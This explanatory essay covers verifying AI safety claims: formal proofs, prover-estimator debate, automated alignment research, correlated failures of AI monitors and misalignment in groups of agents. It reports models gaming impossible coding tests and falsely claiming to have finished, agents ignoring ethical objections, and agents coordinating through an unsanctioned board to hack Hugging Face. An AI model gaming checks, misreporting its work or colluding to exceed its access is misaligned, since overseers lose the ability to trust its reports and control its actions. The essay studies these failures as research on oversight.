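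People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would accept a proof, and someone who heard only that the proof had passed might think it covered every exponent. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, though a reader could easily assume it did.

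Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, or roughly one line for every 7,700 lines of proof. But the writer at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

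OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, raised the same question. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, calls the company's new manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise reviews of them. A committee of five took on the Yang–Mills proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

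On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

A theorem about sorting can be too weak in this way. Someone might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that theorem too. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing.

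Dividing the work still succeeded here. A computer checked the proof, which left the experts with a much smaller question, and they answered it within about a month. But the experts already knew what a Yang–Mills theory should be. Nobody has a comparable definition of "a model that never deceives its users", so a committee checking a formal statement of that property would have much less to compare it with.

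### People who each see one step

Most arguments about AI safety are informal, so people have to check each step, as the kernel does in a formal proof. Ought, the non-profit that developed factored cognition, tested whether they could. In an experiment reported in 2020, it wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. The participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

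Missing context is one likely reason. To take an invented example, someone who sees only the words "I won't soon forget this film" from a critic's review can't tell whether they support the claim that the critic liked it. The kernel avoids this problem because a formal step includes everything needed to judge it.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano also described a more basic difficulty, which they had met in debates between people. A dishonest debater could give a long argument with a false conclusion. The honest debater knew from the conclusion that the argument was wrong, but couldn't say where. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments emerged naturally in the experiments, and think debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards them.

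### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose Alice defends a false argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is flawed, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. The correct estimate for any given step is then a 99% chance that it is sound. The judge has time to examine only one step thoroughly. In an ordinary debate Bob has to choose that step, so on average he finds the flaw in one debate in 100, and Alice wins the rest.

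The judge can't fix this by combining the figures. If she treats the steps as independent, she gets 0.99^100, or a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound, when the true chance is zero. A correct argument whose steps looked equally doubtful would get the same 37%. To be 95% sure that all 100 steps are correct, she would need to be about 99.95% sure of each, but Ought's participants couldn't agree on steps in far shorter arguments.

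For example, it's possible to show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *n* is prime and greater than 2, then 2^(*n* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. A refined version of the test works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers can be so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

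Alice can exploit the difference. She claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. She doesn't need to know the factors to do this. Bob runs the test and knows that at least one range does contain a factor, but he doesn't know which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the range he chooses into ten more, and they repeat this until one number is left. That number almost certainly won't be a factor, and Bob will lose.

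One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail that a person could judge any part of it. An honest Bob can then win without solving impossible problems. But this gives up the main advantage of dividing the argument, which was that the debaters only had to develop the small part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the repeated division but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover, who states the subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely they are to be true. The debate runs as follows:

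1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then states subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
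4. The computer draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim under discussion. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability differs from the result in the direction she bet on, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat the process on it. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that judgement replaces the computer's draw.

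If the result is *z* (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's earlier probability was *p*, Alice receives

stake × bet × (*z* − *p*),

where the bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from round to round.

In the argument with 100 steps, Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is flawed and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every combination the computer draws contains one flawed step, so the conclusion always comes out false, as Bob said, and Alice gains nothing. She then picks a step, which Bob considers 99% likely to be sound, and the judge examines it. With a final stake of 1, the payoffs are:

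| The step Alice picks | How often | Alice bets "too low" | Alice bets "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 99 times in 100 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Flawed | 1 time in 100 | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Alice can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob has to be honest about his uncertainty, which is much easier than finding the flaw. If Alice had admitted at the start that her conclusion was false, she would have received the small opening reward.

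### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are correct, but he gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and again says that exactly one step is flawed. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point wrong about each step. Alice is certain to win if she bets "too low" on any step, but she wins only 0.01.

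Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability to exclude such cases. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. An argument with a lower ρ is more robust. The chain of 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

By contrast, the earlier claim, which two-thirds of the papers on a topic supported, has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If Bob gives such a claim a probability of 0, he must be at least 25 percentage points wrong about some paper, and Alice can win 0.25 by choosing it.

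The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of times the players divide a claim:

- If Alice can find a ρ-stable division and correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average to P/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that he can shrink by computing more.

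With a ρ of 4 and one division, an honest Alice can therefore get a reward of at least 1/16, while Bob can hold an Alice who is right half the time to about 1/32. The honest Alice can get at least 1/16 because a lying Bob eventually has to contradict himself or the human judge. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses. Training that raises Alice's reward should make her more accurate, as long as Bob's training keeps up with hers.

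Alice may lose if she is honest but has only an unstable argument, though instability doesn't help her if she is dishonest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might eventually supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where the argument depends on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for evidence such as scientific studies. Neither method would cover long chains of informal reasoning, which are unstable and can't be checked in Lean. Many arguments about AI safety may take this form.

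The theorem also gives little guidance on how to train Bob. The proof constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the right answers at every step. The limit on his computing power contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at a time. For ten subclaims this factor already exceeds a billion, so a real debate would have to split 100 steps in several stages. The guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

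An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting the second author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. Specialists made this error, which is a modest argument for checking proofs with Lean's kernel wherever possible.

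### When the pieces still need judgement

Lean and debate both divide a problem until they reach claims that a program or a person can settle. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that alignment research can always be divided this way. They examine a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents isn't scheming. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, helped propose both debate and prover-estimator debate.

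Their main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic mistakes. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. A researcher can divide this into narrower questions, such as whether the two models would learn to deceive for the same reasons, but experts may disagree about those too. If the experts all err in the same direction, consulting more of them won't correct the error.

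Training on human approval could make the remaining errors harder to find. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in a large body of work. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 100 in all. Training penalises the errors they catch, which cuts the obvious ones to 10 but leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The agent now makes 110 errors instead of 200. At the same catch rates, the work looks much better because reviewers find only 19 errors, down from 100, but they still miss 91.

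Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. They also cite evidence that models try to appear successful. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors today, partly because they know the tasks are impossible, but they won't have that advantage when an agent reports on an open research question.

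Correct pieces can also combine into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together, and a judge who treated them as independent would be far too confident. They think existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain results that are related like this. Scientists usually discover such mistakes through later experiments, but here the mistake might lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before those experiments happen.

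### How defenders can reply

The case for oversight doesn't require every piece to be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task is useful as long as people judge the pieces more accurately than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. Someone who judges all the evidence at once has to make the same difficult judgements, often without noticing. Dividing the task at least produces a list of these judgements that others can dispute.

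Prover-estimator debate also partly addresses related errors, because Bob assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims and can say that several are likely to fail together. Stability limits the damage even if he doesn't know how the errors are related. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least five of ten papers are wrong, and each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong papers is 0.5, so the chance that five or more are wrong can't exceed 0.5/5, or 10%, however closely the errors are related. This bound is useful, but a 10% chance of error is far too high for a claim about catastrophe. The bound also assumes that the 5% estimate is correct, and a shared mistake about the theory behind the papers could make the true figure much higher.

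Another possibility is to reduce the amount of evidence that people have to combine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

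An experiment could help settle the disagreement if the researchers knew the right answers and the judges didn't. Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, or research completed after the agents' training data ends. They also propose having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them.

Researchers could combine these ideas by giving three groups of non-experts the same papers, some with planted flaws and some with a shared false assumption. One group would judge each paper as a whole with help from an AI assistant. Another would spend the same time judging prover-estimator debates. The third would be given the correct answer to every subquestion and would only have to combine them. If the third group did well and the debate group did badly, the difficulty would be in judging the pieces. If the third group also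 reached confident but wrong conclusions, the difficulty would be in combining the answers.

Defenders should expect the debate group to beat the group with the assistant, and to keep its lead as the debaters become more capable. The experiment would need to include some flaws that neither debater could find, like the factors of a 600-digit number. If Bob could always find the flaw, ordinary debate might do just as well, and we would learn nothing about obfuscated arguments from the experiment.

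## Do separate checks add up to safety of the whole?

A developer who has judged every piece of a safety argument correctly still has to combine the results. Some pieces are claims that must all be true, such as the smaller claims in a safety case. Others are safeguards that back one another up, so harm happens only if all of them fail. A 1% doubt about each piece affects the overall risk very differently in these two cases.

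### Claims that must all hold, safeguards that must all fail

Take five claims, each 99% likely to be true, and picture 100 equally likely situations, with each claim false in exactly one of them. If the claims are false in five different situations, at least one claim is false in 5 cases out of 100. If they are all false in the same situation, at least one is false in only 1 case out of 100. The chance that all five hold is therefore between 95% and 99%, however the claims are related. In general, if claim *i* is false with probability *q*ᵢ, then

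1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ 1 − (the largest *q*ᵢ).

Suppose three safeguards each fail in 1 situation out of 100, and harm gets through only when all three fail at once. The chance of that depends on how much their failures overlap. If the failures are independent, it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three fail in the same situations, it is one in a hundred.

| How the failures overlap | Chance that at least one of five claims is false | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
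|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 0 |
| As often as independence implies | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Always | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Someone who wrongly assumes that the claims are independent underestimates the doubt by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but can be wrong by a factor of 10,000 when making the same mistake about the safeguards.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for one shared reason. Even a partial overlap matters. Suppose three safeguards each fail about once in 100 cases, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. They then fail together about once in 1,000 cases, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that. The RobotCorp team therefore needed a side-claim that no two of its code checks fail for the same reason.

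The bounds on the probability that all the claims are true become less useful as the list grows. With 100 claims that are each 99% likely to be true, as in Alice's 100-step argument, the lower bound is zero.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Redundancy works well against physical wear, because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same does not immediately follow for software, which fails because of design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same faults. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write their own versions of a program and the system uses the majority's answer. The engineers expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

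Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

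The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same case is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), the chance that no version fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. The measured failure rates imply about 126 such cases in a million. There were 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. In two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

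About half the faults involved more than one version, and versions from different universities shared them. For example, several students used the angle between three points to check whether they lie on a straight line. For points on a line, the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. One version failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who have never met make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

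Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, so they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments can't justify the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Testers who ran enough cases to show that safeguards almost never fail together would have tested the combination directly, so they would no longer need to assume independence.

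### Models that make the same mistakes

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents built on 23 models. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200-case test. On a million further cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the versions failed independently. Most of the versions that failed had used the circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them.

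Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. It protected well against one bad program, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419. But it protected poorly against mistakes that several programs shared. The reported figures imply that the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times if the failures had been independent.

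Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, turned this comparison into a measure called redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

A score of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have with independent failures, and 0 means it didn't help. Across 224 programming problems and 12 models, groups of five programs scored 0.44, while groups of five from a single model scored 0.24. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which are the kind of difficult cases where a backup is most useful.

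Different models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. A company that uses one model to monitor another should expect the monitor to miss some mistakes for the same reason.

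This agreement arises partly because some wrong answers are plausible. But a question that misleads every model is a common cause of failure, and it doesn't matter to someone relying on a backup why both systems failed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%.

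*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the variance of a single forecast's error. At *r* = 0.77 that is 85%, compared with a third if the errors were independent, so the second and third forecasts add very little.

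None of these studies measured safeguards. Monitors and access controls might have less in common than two models answering the same test questions, particularly if some of the safeguards don't use a language model. But the evidence is consistent enough that a developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI monitors should have to show that the monitors fail independently.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

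Something failed in every example so far, but a combination can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, as probably happened with the Mars Polar Lander. For example, a company might have one AI agent that can add suppliers to its records and another that can approve payments to any supplier in those records. Neither could steal money alone, but together they could pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Companies usually give these two jobs to different people for this reason.

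Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a paper from March, reduces the problem to its smallest form. There are two harmless capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, one forbidden capability, *f*, and a rule that anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ also has *f*. To check a set of capabilities, one adds everything the rules allow and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure, written cl. In this example,

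cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

Each agent passes its own check, but the pair fails. Improving the separate checks would not help, because both results are already correct.

Spera admits that the mathematical fact is old. Logicians knew of equivalent examples, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. Spera's contribution is to apply the fact to AI agents that combine tools. In 900 recorded runs of such agents, Spera found that 42.6% included at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Joint requirements are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to anything dangerous.

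When the rules are known, a computer can check a whole group of agents quickly, because it only has to calculate one closure. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one capability makes it safe. This appears to be a mistake, since one can remove each capability in turn and recalculate the closure. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard, because there may be enormously many. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of rules for what a general-purpose model can do with its tools.

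In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion about combining safe agents. They also prove, more broadly, that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent that runs programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can determine this, but it may need an impractical amount of computing. These results concern the worst case, so engineers can still prove that a particular, restricted system is safe, as they did with the braking controller.

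### Groups of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with a single agent that used the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the team acted as a consulting firm. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which an American regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. In the other two tasks, agents playing programmers built a news recommendation system or a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care.

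With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score for the proposals measured how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. For the software, it measured the share of recommended articles that were misinformation or the share of sepsis cases the policy missed. The table shows how far the teams scored below the single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

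| Task | Shortfall with Opus 4.1 | Shortfall with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis policy | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but 78% of the gap between them and the teams in the consulting tasks remained after the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

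The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was part of the cause. An agent that saw the whole task considered its ethics, but an agent that only had to prepare financial projections usually didn't, because nobody had written ethics into its part of the job. Some agents did object, but others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Agents that reviewed code tended to run the existing tests and approve it. One agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

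The newer model nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task. On news recommendations, the team and the single agent improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap for two OpenAI models, but these comparisons were weak because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. Shen and colleagues also designed the tasks to make ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work.

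*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a simpler effect. The researchers gave identical agents a choice between two opinions and let them respond to what the others supported. A group that began evenly split settled on the opinion the model favoured, but when enough agents began with the other opinion, the whole group adopted it. The effect depended on the model and the pair of opinions, and one Llama model didn't show it on a pair where another model did.

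*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such experiments and argues that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee an aligned group. But it cautions that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were fully aligned beforehand. They therefore don't show that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, since the groups may have brought out faults that the agents already had. A developer who tested the agents only one at a time would have the same practical problem either way, because those tests didn't predict how the group would behave.

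The problem has also occurred outside experiments. OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 agents that should have had no contact with one another pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

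### Making the checks add up

Developers can respond by choosing safeguards that fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for causes that could defeat several components at once and change the design to remove them. An AI company might add a fixed spending limit to back up a monitor that uses a language model, because the limit can't share the monitor's misunderstandings. If it needs two models, it can choose ones that seem to work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how similarly two models work by compressing their texts together, since texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file. They then measured how often 38 models made the same mistakes on ten other sets of questions, allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to give. On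 a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086.

Diversity costs money, because someone has to build and maintain each safeguard, and it may also reduce accuracy. If the best models are the most alike, as Kim and colleagues found, a company that wants a different model may have to accept a weaker one. To find out whether the diversity works, developers should measure how often the second safeguard fails on cases the first has missed. If two monitors each miss 5% of bad actions and their misses are independent, 0.25% get past both. If the second misses 40% of what the first missed, 2% get past both. Redundancy effectiveness gives the same kind of information for groups that vote. A score near 1 on difficult cases would be much more reassuring than a high average.

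Contracts can deal with dangerous combinations of harmless parts. The contract for the payment agent could guarantee that it pays only suppliers added by a person, on the assumption that no other agent can create or alter supplier records. Ordinary access controls can enforce this assumption. The company loses some flexibility, because a person now has to add every supplier, and it has to work out which interactions need a contract. A separate team could test the contracts by trying to cause harm with all the agents running together. If they cause harm while every contract holds, the contracts have missed an interaction. If skilled testers stop finding such cases, even after the company adds new tools, the contracts are probably close to complete.

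Another option is to use conservative bounds that don't assume independence. For claims that must all hold, developers add up the probabilities that each is false. For safeguards that back one another up, they use only the failure rate of the best one. This can require much more testing. Suppose a company wants to show that harm gets past three safeguards less than once in 10,000 cases. If it could assume independence, each safeguard would need a failure rate below about 4.6%, which takes roughly 65 trials without a failure to show. Without that assumption, one safeguard has to reach 1 in 10,000 by itself, which takes 30,000 such trials. The bound is also only accurate if the failure rates used to calculate it are. Developers can check those rates by setting bounds in advance for many systems and counting how many systems fail more often than their bound allows.

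Finally, developers can test the combination itself, as Shen and colleagues recommend. There are far too many combinations to test them all. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million groups in total. The order in which agents take turns can also matter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which changing the order altered a group's decisions, even with the same models and prompts. Developers therefore have to test the group and arrangement they plan to use, and repeat the tests when they change a model or a tool. Even this may be impractical for very large groups, as Clymer and colleagues warned in the last of their six steps.

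Joint tests could also show when separate ones are enough. One set of researchers could use the results of tests on individual agents to predict how groups of those agents will behave on new tasks, before anyone tests the groups. If the predictions were accurate across many tasks and group sizes, developers would have good reason to rely more on individual tests. The tasks would have to be varied, because someone who tested Opus 4.5 only on consulting and sepsis would have concluded that the gap between teams and single agents had almost disappeared.
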